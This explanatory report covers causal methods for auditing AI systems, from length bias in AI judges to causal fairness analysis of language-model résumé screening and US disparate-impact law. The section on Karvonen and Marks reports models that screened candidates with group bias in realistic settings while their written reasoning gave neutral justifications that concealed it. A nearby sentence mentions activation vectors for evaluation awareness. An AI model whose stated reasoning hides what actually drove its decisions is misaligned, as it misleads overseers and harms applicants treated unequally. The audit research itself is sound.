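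AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. Because developers could win more comparisons by making their models' answers longer, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced an adjusted score. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. It then calculates what the regression would predict if the difference in length were zero. The adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, which is based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

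But length mediates the effect of the choice of model on the judge's verdict. Some of its influence is bias, and some comes from useful content that takes space to write. Setting the difference in length to zero can remove both.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared the scores with human preferences for three kinds of GPT-4 answers. The table shows how often each kind beat the baseline.

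| Kind of answer | People | AI judge, unadjusted | AI judge, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Enhanced quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The adjustment moved the judge's verdicts further from people's in all three cases. It turned a clear win for the higher-quality answers into a tie. This is compatible with the better correlation across the leaderboard, where models may differ in length for reasons that have little to do with quality. But people may prefer long answers for bad reasons, so agreement with them doesn't prove usefulness.

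*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression also needs both long and short answers from every model, a positivity condition that AlpacaEval does not check. If a model always writes long answers, its score at the baseline's length is an extrapolation. The paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter answers, which would replace the extrapolation with an experiment.

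Overcorrection also affects reward models, which score answers during training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that some recent reward models penalise verbose answers. The paper's standard is that length should not make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. This is narrower than requiring reward models to ignore length.

The right adjustment depends on the claim. A buyer who wants to know whether users will prefer a new system should not adjust for answer length, but should use human labels to correct the judge's scores. A developer who wants to know whether the system writes better answers of a given length should hold length fixed, preferably by asking for answers of that length.

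### Learning the causal graph from data

The methods above require the analyst to know which variables are confounders and which are mediators. In causal discovery, the analyst tries to learn this from the data, mainly by checking which variables stop being related once others are held fixed.

Suppose that, in records of drone flights, temperature is related to hard landings, but not among flights with the same amount of ice on the wings. This fits three graphs:

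- temperature → ice → hard landing
- hard landing → ice → temperature
- temperature ← ice → hard landing

All three imply the same pattern, so data from more flights would not help choose between them. An engineer who knows that ice on a wing doesn't change the air temperature can rule out the last two.

Data can sometimes determine the direction of a causal arrow without such help. If wind and distance are unrelated overall but related among flights that used the same amount of fuel, then fuel use is a common effect of both. Even this inference assumes that the data include every common cause. A lack of correlation can also mislead. *Salesforce CausalAI Library* (2023) gives an example in which X causes Y although their correlation is zero. Discovery software, including that library, therefore usually lets experts specify some causal relations in advance.

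### The AI Robustness tool

The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has built causal discovery into AI Robustness (AIR), a tool for testing classifiers. AIR estimates how much a change in circumstances affects an outcome and compares this estimate with the effect that the classifier's predictions imply.

*Using end-to-end Causal Inference to Assess AI/ML Classifier Health* (Testa, 2024) illustrates AIR with a military unit that flies drones from two bases, Home and Away. The unit trained a classifier to predict whether a mission will obtain its images. Its predictions sometimes imply that the choice of base hardly matters. AIR checks this in four steps.

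1. It learns a causal graph from the data, which are usually the classifier's training data. A knowledge file from the user limits the possible graphs by sorting the 19 variables into nine levels, from mission urgency at the top to images acquired at the bottom. Variables can affect those further down but not those above them.
2. It looks for adjustment sets, which are groups of variables that remove the confounding when the analyst adjusts for them. There can be more than one. If urgency affects both success and the choice of region, and region affects success only through the choice of base, adjusting for either urgency or region is enough.
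3. It estimates the effect of the base on the probability of success once with each of two adjustment sets, and gives an interval for each.
4. It compares the classifier's implied effect with both intervals. Inside both, the classifier passes. Inside only one, the user should consider checking the data behind the other. Outside both, AIR reports significant bias.

The drone classifier fell outside both intervals. Testa advises mission planners to be wary of its predictions for this purpose and suggests focusing retraining on mission urgency and the sensitivity of the region, the two variables AIR had adjusted for.

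This result depends on the knowledge file, which places urgency and region before the choice of base in the causal order, so they can be confounders. If the choice of base had determined which regions the drones visited, region would be a mediator, and AIR should not have adjusted for it. Comparing two adjustment sets is a partial check, because both should give about the same answer if the graph is right. But both could give the same wrong answer if they omit the same confounder.

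A classifier that falls outside the intervals may still predict ordinary missions well. But if its inputs also include distance and fuel consumption, which depend on the base, then changing only the base leaves out any effect that runs through them. The classifier could therefore be a poor guide to which base to use. AIR's comparison is most useful when someone intends to use a predictive model for such a decision.

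There is little published evidence that AIR is accurate. Testa presents the drone case as a demonstration, with no known true effect to compare with the intervals, and calls the tool "a work in progress". Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Tool Helps Federal Agencies Detect AI Bias and Build Trust* invites Defense Department partners to try AIR and give feedback, but reports no test results. A convincing test would be to run AIR on systems where an experiment had already measured the effect, and count how often its intervals contained the measured value.

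### ARC's causal ratings

ARC, a rating tool from the University of South Carolina (Lakkaraju, Valluru and colleagues, *ARC*), starts from a fixed causal graph instead of learning one. The graph contains a treatment, such as a change to the input; an outcome, such as the model's error; and a protected attribute that may affect both. ARC measures how far outcomes differ between groups, how much the treatment's estimated effect changes after adjustment for the protected attribute, and how strongly the treatment affects the outcome. It then turns these scores into ratings that let users compare models.

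AIR checks whether a classifier's predictions match an effect in the world, while ARC examines how a model's behaviour varies with its inputs. ARC's task is often easier because an evaluator can apply every change to every input, which removes confounding by design. When the treatment is instead a recorded characteristic, such as the size of a loan, the rating depends on the fixed causal graph being correct.

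The ratings are also relative to the models in the comparison. On a German credit dataset, ARC rated logistic regression the most balanced model, but the only alternative was a model that predicted at random. Lakkaraju's *Rating AI Models for Robustness Through a Causal Lens* reports that ratings helped people compare the robustness of forecasting models in an earlier user study. This is evidence that the ratings are useful as a display, but it doesn't show whether they reflect real causal effects. Lakkaraju plans to examine that by calculating how much hidden bias would overturn the findings.

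## How much of a gap between groups does an AI system cause, and by which route?

Fairness audits often begin with selection rates, the share of each group that is selected. In autumn 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the 4,321 women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. William O'Connell examined each department separately in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975). Of 85 departments, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six significantly fewer men. Women had more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

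The textbook *Statistics* by David Freedman, Robert Pisani and Roger Purves gives figures for the six largest departments.

| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
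| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

The raw gap is 14 points in favour of men. If we give both sexes the same mix of departments, as the adjustment formula did for easy and hard queries in the router example, the rates become 38.7% for men and 43.0% for women, a gap of about 4 points in favour of women.

This doesn't settle whether Berkeley treated women fairly. Difficulty was a confounder in the router example, but an applicant's choice of department is a mediator between sex and admission. Adjusting for it therefore removes from the estimate any disadvantage that runs through that choice. For example, if the university had funded few places in the fields that women preferred, the adjusted figures would not show the resulting disadvantage.

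The adjusted figures may also be wrong about what happened inside departments. They are right only if no unrecorded variable affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Preparation could do both. Suppose that in one department half of the male applicants are well prepared, compared with 80% of the female applicants, because women apply there only if they are very strong. The department admits 60% of well-prepared men but 48% of well-prepared women, and 20% of other men but 8% of other women. Its admission rates are

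Men: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

Women: 0.8 × 48% + 0.2 × 8% = 40%

The rates are equal even though every woman's chance is 12 points lower than an equally prepared man's. The choice of department is a collider here as well as a mediator, since sex and preparation both affect it.

When an employer uses a language model to score résumés, men and women may receive different average scores because the model responds to signs of an applicant's sex, because the two groups have different qualifications, or because they differ in something else, such as age.

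### The standard fairness model

Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim proposed a general way of separating these possibilities in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2024). Their standard fairness model sorts the variables into four groups, as Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, explain:

- X is the protected attribute, such as sex.
- Z contains background variables that are associated with X but not caused by it, such as age.
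- W contains mediators that X may affect, such as education and experience.
- Y is the outcome, such as the score a résumé receives.

The analyst doesn't have to say how the variables within Z or within W affect each other. But the model assumes no hidden confounding between the groups of variables, as Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*. The model also treats sex or race as something that one could set to a different value, which some philosophers and statisticians dispute.

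Let X = 0 for women and X = 1 for men. Y(1) is the score an applicant would get as a man, and W(0) is the set of qualifications the applicant would have as a woman. Y(1, W(0)) combines them: it is the score an applicant would get as a man with the qualifications they would have had as a woman. With E for an average, the definitions are

Observed gap = E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0]

Total effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

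Direct effect = E[Y(1, W(0))] − E[Y(0)]

Indirect effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, W(0))]

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. The difference between the observed gap and the total effect is the spurious effect, which comes from variables like age.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters to split the gap by route. A model scores applicants from 0 to 100, the men and women are the same age, and experience is the only qualification.

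| | Share with long experience | Score with long experience | Score without it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 82 | 62 | 70 |
| Men | 55% | 79 | 59 | 70 |

Men with women's distribution of experience would average 0.4 × 79 + 0.6 × 59 = 67. The direct effect is 67 − 70 = −3, the indirect effect is 70 − 67 = +3, and the total effect is zero. The model scores men 3 points lower than women with the same experience, but men's longer experience offsets this, so an auditor who compared only the averages would find no gap.

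No applicant is a man with the qualifications he would have had as a woman, so the figure of 67 has to come from a formula:

E[Y(1, W(0))] = Σ_z Σ_w E[Y | X = 1, w, z] × P(w | X = 0, z) × P(z)

The estimate weights men's scores at each level of qualification by how common that level is among women of the same background. This requires that there be men at every level of qualification that women have, a condition called positivity. The estimate also requires that no unrecorded variable affects both the qualifications and the score.

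The split can depend on which group is the baseline. Suppose women scored 76 with long experience and 66 without it. They would still average 70, and the direct effect would still be −3. But women with men's distribution of experience would average 71.5, so with men as the baseline, the direct and indirect effects would each be only 1.5 points in size. The results differ because long experience is now worth 20 points to a man and 10 to a woman.

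Published definitions of direct and indirect effects differ. Berarducci and colleagues measure the indirect effect by giving women men's experience, which produces +1.5 in this example. Their definition gives a direct effect of −3, so the two do not add up to the total effect of zero. A reader comparing audits needs to know which definition each one used.

### How the choice of variables changes the answer

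Berarducci and colleagues built a tool that calculates these effects and has a language model write a report on them. They demonstrated it twice on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records and is widely used in fairness research. Both times they measured the effect of sex on having a low income.

In the first analysis, education was a confounder and working hours were a mediator. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect accounted for about 16 of those points. In the second analysis, the confounders were native country and relationship (a person's position in the household), and the mediators were working hours and occupation. The gap was 17 points, but the total effect was only 0.5 points. The other 97% of the gap was spurious, nearly all of it through relationship, and the researchers concluded that there was "no substantial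 discrimination".

Neither analysis is easy to defend. Sex can affect how much education people get, so education is probably a mediator. The relationship variable has separate values for husbands and wives, and almost all husbands in the data are men. Adjusting for it requires comparing men and women who are both husbands, so positivity fails. The two analyses show that an auditor can reclassify most of a gap from "direct" to "spurious" by choosing different variables, without changing the data or the formulas.

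### What PopResume found

Applying these methods to résumé screening requires résumés with known demographics, which real collections usually omit. Researchers often insert a name or a stated sex into existing résumés instead, but this breaks the natural relation between sex and qualifications. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 synthetic résumés intended to preserve this relation, covering five occupations: nurses (17,632), schoolteachers (16,188), software developers (13,370), accountants and auditors (7,784), and construction labourers (5,910).

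The researchers took each person's sex, race, age, state and education from a US population survey, and estimated years of experience from a second survey. They drew names from official records, matching first names to sex and age, and surnames to race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé.

The researchers split the mediators into job qualifications (education and experience) and proxies (name and state), which are features that can stand in for a protected attribute. The indirect effect is then the sum of a qualifications effect and a proxy effect. The sizes of these two effects can depend on which set is changed first, so the researchers averaged the results from both orders.

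Four language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) scored the résumés as text. Four models (Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) scored images of the résumés, with and without a synthetic photo of the applicant. All of these models are small or old by late-2026 standards. The study covered five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes (sex and race) and four models per format, for a total of 120 cases. For each case, Yu and colleagues calculated doubly robust estimates and counted an effect as present if its 95% interval excluded zero.

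| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| A direct effect, although the résumé doesn't state the attribute and has no photo | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel out, leaving no detectable total effect | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

A gap between groups can arise by several routes at once. When GPT-4o-mini scored software developers, the direct effect of being a man was −0.88 points, the effect through qualifications was +1.63, and the effect through proxies was −0.78. The total was −0.03, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.11. If these estimates are right, a comparison of average scores would have missed all three effects because they nearly cancel out.

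Most of the direct effects were smaller than 2 points on the 100-point scale. Whether that matters depends on how many applicants score close to the employer's cutoff. The patterns defined by the absence of an effect are also less certain than they appear, because an interval that includes zero may also include sizeable effects. For example, Llama 3.1's scores for male and female teachers are classified as showing an effect through qualifications only. The estimated qualifications effect was 0.83 points, but the interval for the proxy effect, −0.58 to 0.67, includes effects nearly as large.

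A further problem is that the survey data describe people who already work in each occupation rather than people who apply. Sex and qualifications can both affect who becomes a nurse. Male and female nurses may therefore differ in education even if sex has no effect on education, and the analysis would attribute that difference to sex.

### Can a model that sees only a résumé have a direct effect?

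Yu and colleagues interpret the 49 direct effects as evidence that models infer sex or race from features such as names and education, then use the inference in their scores. But if a model infers sex from a name, sex affects the score through the name and that inference, so this is a proxy effect rather than a direct one.

When there is no photo, the score depends only on the résumé's contents and the randomness in the model. Let T be the complete résumé. An applicant's sex cannot change the score if T stays the same, so

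E[Y(1, T(0))] = E[Y(0)]

and the direct effect is exactly zero. A non-zero estimate means that the variables in the analysis left out something in the résumé that varies with sex, or that the estimate is wrong.

The way the analysis grouped names could produce such a result. Yu and colleagues replaced each first name with broad categories to make the estimates more stable. A name counted as male-typical or female-typical if more than 75% of the people with it were of that sex, and otherwise as neutral. They did something similar for age, sorted surnames into four racial categories, grouped the states into four regions, and cut seven levels of education to three. The models, however, received the actual name, state and degree.

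Suppose the neutral category contains two equally common names. Men make up 70% of the people with the first name and 30% of those with the second. A model gives résumés with the first name 72 points and otherwise identical résumés with the second name 68. Within the neutral category, the averages are

Men: 0.7 × 72 + 0.3 × 68 = 70.8

Women: 0.3 × 72 + 0.7 × 68 = 69.2

An analysis that holds only the category fixed finds a direct effect of 1.6 points. One that holds the actual name fixed finds none.

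Grouping is therefore a plausible explanation for at least some of the 49 cases. Yu and colleagues do not report an analysis with ungrouped names, so the number is unknown. Using the actual names would also worsen another problem. Very few men have names typical of women, so there is little data on how men with such names would score, and doubly robust estimation can't make up for that.

E[Y(1, W(0))] has a plus sign in the direct effect and a minus sign in the indirect effect. If its estimate is 3 points too high, the estimated direct effect is 3 points too high, the estimated indirect effect is 3 points too low, and the estimated total effect is unchanged. This is the same pattern as discrimination that is hidden because the direct and indirect effects cancel.

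Some of the PopResume estimates show this pattern. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's scores of accountants' text résumés, the estimated direct effect of being a man was +5.25, the proxy effect was −6.21 and the total effect was +1.08. The true direct effect must be zero, so the whole +1.08 came through the contents of the résumé, and the large opposing effects are at least partly artefacts. Qualifications and names could still have opposing effects, because both are in the text.

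Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked their method on models with a known bias. Text résumés already provide part of such a check, because the correct direct effect is known to be zero. The method found a non-zero direct effect in most cases.

Photos are different because the analysis did not include them among the mediators, so a direct effect can be the effect of what a photo shows. Adding photos clearly increased the size of the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The largest change was in InternVL2's scores for construction labourers, where the direct effect of being a man rose from 0.14 to 7.36 points. The image generator may have given men and women different hairstyles or glasses, so some of the increase could be a response to appearance rather than sex.

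### What a name swap identifies

An evaluator can avoid much of this estimation by changing the name on a résumé and having the system score it again. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used this method on human employers in the early 2000s. They sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and résumés with typically White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

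With a language model, both versions of each résumé can go to the same model. The average difference is

E[Y | do(name = male), rest of résumé] − E[Y | do(name = female), rest of résumé]

The evaluator chose the name, so its effect is not confounded, but the test measures only that effect. A model that ignores names and penalises career breaks would pass, even if it rejected far more women than men. A name can also suggest someone's age or social class, so an effect of names is not always an effect of sex or race.

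A name swap also measures the effect only in the setting of the test. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show that an artificial setting can mislead. They gave models real résumés from information technology, with names that signalled race and sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions to avoid bias. Earlier researchers had found that such instructions removed most bias in a simple version of the task, and the models Karvonen and Marks tested showed very little bias in that version.

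The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12% between groups. The tested models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications that did not reveal the bias.

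One possible reason is that a small preference can change more decisions when the process is selective. If a model interviews 99 of every 100 candidates, a preference can change very few decisions, but if it interviews only 10, many candidates may be close to the cutoff. Selectivity can't be the whole explanation, because company details alone also produced bias. An auditor should therefore test a screening tool with the employer's own instructions, job descriptions and cutoff.

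Deleting names from résumés is not enough to prevent bias, because other details can also signal a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks still found bias when they removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to signal a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory to signal a White one.

The researchers acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige, region or academic focus. Morehouse, a men's college, signals sex as well as race. Their best evidence that race mattered comes from editing the activations of open models. They used a separate dataset to find directions associated with race and sex, then moved each activation to the midpoint between the groups. This reduced the bias from college names. Across their experiments, the remaining bias was usually below 1% and always below 2.5%.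 As with vectors for evaluation awareness, the directions might also carry related information, such as prestige, so the result supports the racial explanation without proving it.

### Auditing one decision at a time

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tests which individual decisions depend on protected attributes and their listed proxies. The method sets all of these features at once to the values of the advantaged group, keeps the other features fixed, and scores the case again. It flags the decision if the new score falls on the other side of the cutoff.

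Barach tested this on the Adult dataset, using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for being selected, and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk assessments. On Adult, the features changed the average score by 15.5 points more in favour of the advantaged group than of the disadvantaged group. Ranking decisions by the size of the change placed a flipped decision above an unflipped one 96% of the time, compared with 67% for ranking by group membership. Reviewing the top 5% of decisions in that ranking found 55% of the people the features had harmed, compared with 6% for a review based on group membership.

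These figures are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because Barach defines a biased decision as one that flips when the listed features change, and the ranking uses the change in score that causes the flip. Anyone who can calculate the ranking can also observe the flips directly. The test shows that the size of the change is useful for ordering cases for review, but not that the method finds discrimination by any independent standard.

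The list of features also determines what the method can find. The method treats education, working hours and type of employer as merit, although they are correlated with protected attributes. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap in selection rates but did not close it. Barach attributes the remaining gap to these correlations, but the method cannot show whether that gap is acceptable.

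### Which routes are legitimate?

No estimate can show that a route is legitimate. Yu and colleagues treat education and experience as acceptable routes and names and addresses as unacceptable ones, but say that the right classification depends on law and context. For particular jobs, there are good reasons to disagree with their choices. US states license nurses, so a nurse's state may be relevant to whether a hospital can employ them. A degree may have little to do with construction work. Years of experience can predict performance, but they can also reflect time women spent caring for children or past discrimination by other employers.

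Changing which variables count as legitimate reasons for a difference in scores can change the conclusion of an audit without changing the model's behaviour. An auditor who decided that experience was not a legitimate reason would count its effect against the model. Whoever is responsible for the hiring policy should make this decision, subject to the law, and the audit report should list the chosen variables and explain the choice.

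A moral distinction between routes can be clear even when the data can't separate the corresponding effects. Okanović and colleagues let the user choose which routes to keep when a language model generates text about people. In their example, sex may affect education, education may affect employment, and both may affect salary. If the user allows differences in salary that run through education, the data and the causal graph are enough to identify the effects to keep and those to remove. But if the user allows routes through employment and not routes through education alone, the usual assumptions no longer guarantee identification, because employment itself depends partly on education. They guarantee it only if the set of allowed variables also includes every cause of its members that sex affects, which here includes education.

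### US law on disparate impact

Disparate impact is the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results, even if nobody intended them. In employment, the main federal source is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Congress amended in 1991 to include the doctrine explicitly. A claimant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even if the employer shows this, the claimant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

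The Supreme Court had recognised the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The employer required a high-school diploma for certain jobs, which excluded far more Black than White workers. The Court held the requirement unlawful because the employer had not shown that the diploma was related to performance. An effect that runs through education therefore does not automatically count as business necessity, although PopResume's categories might suggest that it does.

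Title VII also involves a different treatment from the standard fairness model. The model is used to estimate how an applicant's sex affects the score, while a Title VII claim depends on whether the employer's practice causes the unequal result. Suppose a screening tool passes 60% of men and 45% of women, and the employer's previous method would have passed 55% and 50% of the same applicants. Replacing the old method with the tool widens the gap from 5 points to 15. An employer can measure this by running both methods on the same applications, without deciding whether sex is a cause or which variables are mediators. A court might choose a different comparison, but the auditor has to choose one before saying how much of the gap the tool causes.

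Most audits start with the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool in the example fails at 75% (45/60), while the old method passes at 91%. According to Barach, New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual independent audits that report selection rates and the ratios between them. An auditor cannot tell from these figures which route produced a gap.

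Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact theory. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to drop it. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a formal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, an employer only needs to show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Claimants must prove that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. Under the statute, claimants need to identify an alternative only if the employer has justified its practice.

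The opinion did not change the statute. It binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain possible. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) expects employers to use the department's arguments in court. The legal scholars Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson contend that the opinion misreads the statute and misdescribes how the standard of proof works, according to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

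The four-fifths rule may lose its official status. The EEOC has proposed withdrawing its decades-old hiring guidelines and sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. An employer could still face a private lawsuit over a gap in selection rates.

The Supreme Court may also affect disparate impact doctrine indirectly. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a case about admissions to selective middle schools in Maryland. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that the question is whether a group that says a race-neutral policy targeted it must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. The case does not concern Title VII, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the decision could influence how courts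 treat disparate impact in employment.

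## Should a decision stay the same had the person belonged to another group?

Disparate impact concerns how a practice affects whole groups, but Title VII also prohibits an employer from rejecting an individual because of sex. In 2020 the Supreme Court described a test for this: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage as one of many examples of a causal idea of discrimination in law, social science and computer science.

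Direct and indirect effects are usually averages, which can hide opposite effects on different people. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore proposed a standard for individuals. A prediction is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other recorded features and Ŷ(a) the prediction the person would get as a member of group a. The condition is

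P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. Both sides are about the same person, who actually belongs to group a and has features x. If the group affects some of those features, they change along with it. A name swap, by contrast, changes one input and leaves the rest of the résumé alone.

### Computing a counterfactual

Suppose an employer accepts applicants who score at least 70 on a test. There are two groups of applicants, and those in group 1 have had coaching that adds 10 points to their scores. An invented structural causal model of the score is

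X = 50 + 10A + U

where A is 0 or 1 and U is a background variable for everything else that affects the score, such as ability and luck. In both groups, U has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. An applicant from group 0 scores 65, and the employer rejects them. Finding out how they would have done in group 1 takes three steps.

1. Infer the background variable. Since 65 = 50 + 0 + U, U is 15.
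2. Change the attribute to A = 1.
3. Recompute the score: 50 + 10 + 15 = 75.

The applicant would have passed, so the employer's rule is not counterfactually fair. Hiding the applicant's group would not help, because the rule already ignores it. The employer could instead subtract 10 points from group 1's scores and accept anyone with an adjusted score of at least 60. This applicant's adjusted score is 65 in either group, so they pass.

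The fair rule has to use the protected attribute to cancel that attribute's effect. US employers could not lawfully do this for race or sex, because the 1991 amendments to Title VII prohibit adjusting employment test scores on those grounds.

Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges this group. In a linear model, regressing on both colour and race removes the overcharge.

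The researchers also tried their method on data from 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. A model that used all the variables, including race and sex, had a typical error of 0.873. Leaving out race and sex raised the error to 0.894. Two counterfactually fair versions were less accurate, with errors of 0.918 and 0.929. The researchers checked fairness on data simulated from their own causal model, which shows how the predictors behave if that model is right.

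### Why the data cannot settle the answer

The equation for the test assumes that coaching adds exactly 10 points to everyone's score. The employer's data show only that group 1 averages 60 and group 0 averages 50, with the same spread. If coaching helps some people more than others, an applicant's potential scores X(0) and X(1) are less than perfectly correlated. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) uses a model of this kind to show that changing the correlation, ρ, can change the counterfactual without changing the data.

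If the scores are normally distributed, the applicant who scored 65 in group 0 would have scored 60 + 15ρ on average in group 1, with a standard deviation of 10√(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation ρ | Average score in group 1 | Chance of scoring at least 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 72 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 67.5 | 39% |
| 0 | 60 | 16% |

Every row fits the data equally well, because no applicant has a score from both groups. A randomised trial of coaching would reveal its average benefit but not ρ, because each participant would have a score with coaching or without it, but not both.

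The adjusted rule has the same problem. It leaves group 1's cutoff at 70 and lowers group 0's to 60, so it accepts this applicant. But unless ρ is 1, it might have rejected them had they belonged to group 1.

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally untestable, even with experimental data on every variable. They recommend treating causal models as provisional. When several models are plausible, a developer can require predictions to be approximately fair under all of them.

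More recently, researchers have used language models to generate the counterfactuals. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) had a model with 8 billion parameters rewrite people's records as if a protected attribute had been different. They prompted it to avoid stereotypes and to change only features that the attribute could plausibly affect. They then steered a classifier's activations to make its predictions fairer. Using a language model saves the work of writing equations, but its guesses replace the causal model. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the true counterfactuals are unobservable and that their results depend on the assumed causes.

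### The dispute over demographic parity

A system satisfies demographic parity if its predictions have the same distribution in every group. For yes-or-no decisions, this means equal selection rates. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that the two standards are nearly equivalent. If so, an auditor could skip the causal model and compare selection rates.

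Rosenblatt and Witter derive counterfactual fairness from parity by treating the output of any predictor that satisfies parity as the background variable. Since a person's group does not affect the background variable, the prediction would be the same if the person belonged to another group. In the test example, the adjusted rule accepts about 16% of each group, so it satisfies parity. Their construction would treat the adjusted score as a fixed trait of the applicant, which amounts to assuming ρ is 1.

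Silva objects that this confuses a mathematical construct with a real cause. If the true value of ρ is 0.5, the adjusted rule still accepts 16% of each group but is not counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the causal model. Their theorem covers the case where one can choose the model freely.

An auditor does not have that freedom, because a claim of counterfactual fairness is about what would have happened to real applicants. The theorem still shows that a developer whose system has equal selection rates can always construct a causal model that makes it look counterfactually fair, so such a claim means little without independent reasons to believe the model.

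The two sides also disagree about whether counterfactual fairness guarantees parity. Rosenblatt and Witter prove that it does if the background variables are independent of the protected attribute. Silva accepts this in the simplest case but not in general. Suppose an employer hires by age alone and one group is older than the other, but group membership did not cause the age difference. Changing an applicant's group would not change their age or the decision, so the rule is counterfactually fair, but the selection rates differ.

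Rosenblatt and Witter also report that two simple algorithms for parity outperformed the three methods from Kusner's paper in fairness, accuracy and speed. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because they implemented one of the three methods by merely leaving out the protected attributes, an approach that Kusner and colleagues had explicitly rejected.

### What fairness constraints can cost

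Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, studied what happens when an institution has to satisfy counterfactual fairness or a related definition. In their main example, a college has places for a share b of its applicants and knows only their race and test scores. It wants more graduates and more students from an underrepresented target group. The value of admitting an applicant with features x is

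u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × 1[x is in the target group]

where λ is the weight on diversity, which can be zero or more and may differ between decision-makers.

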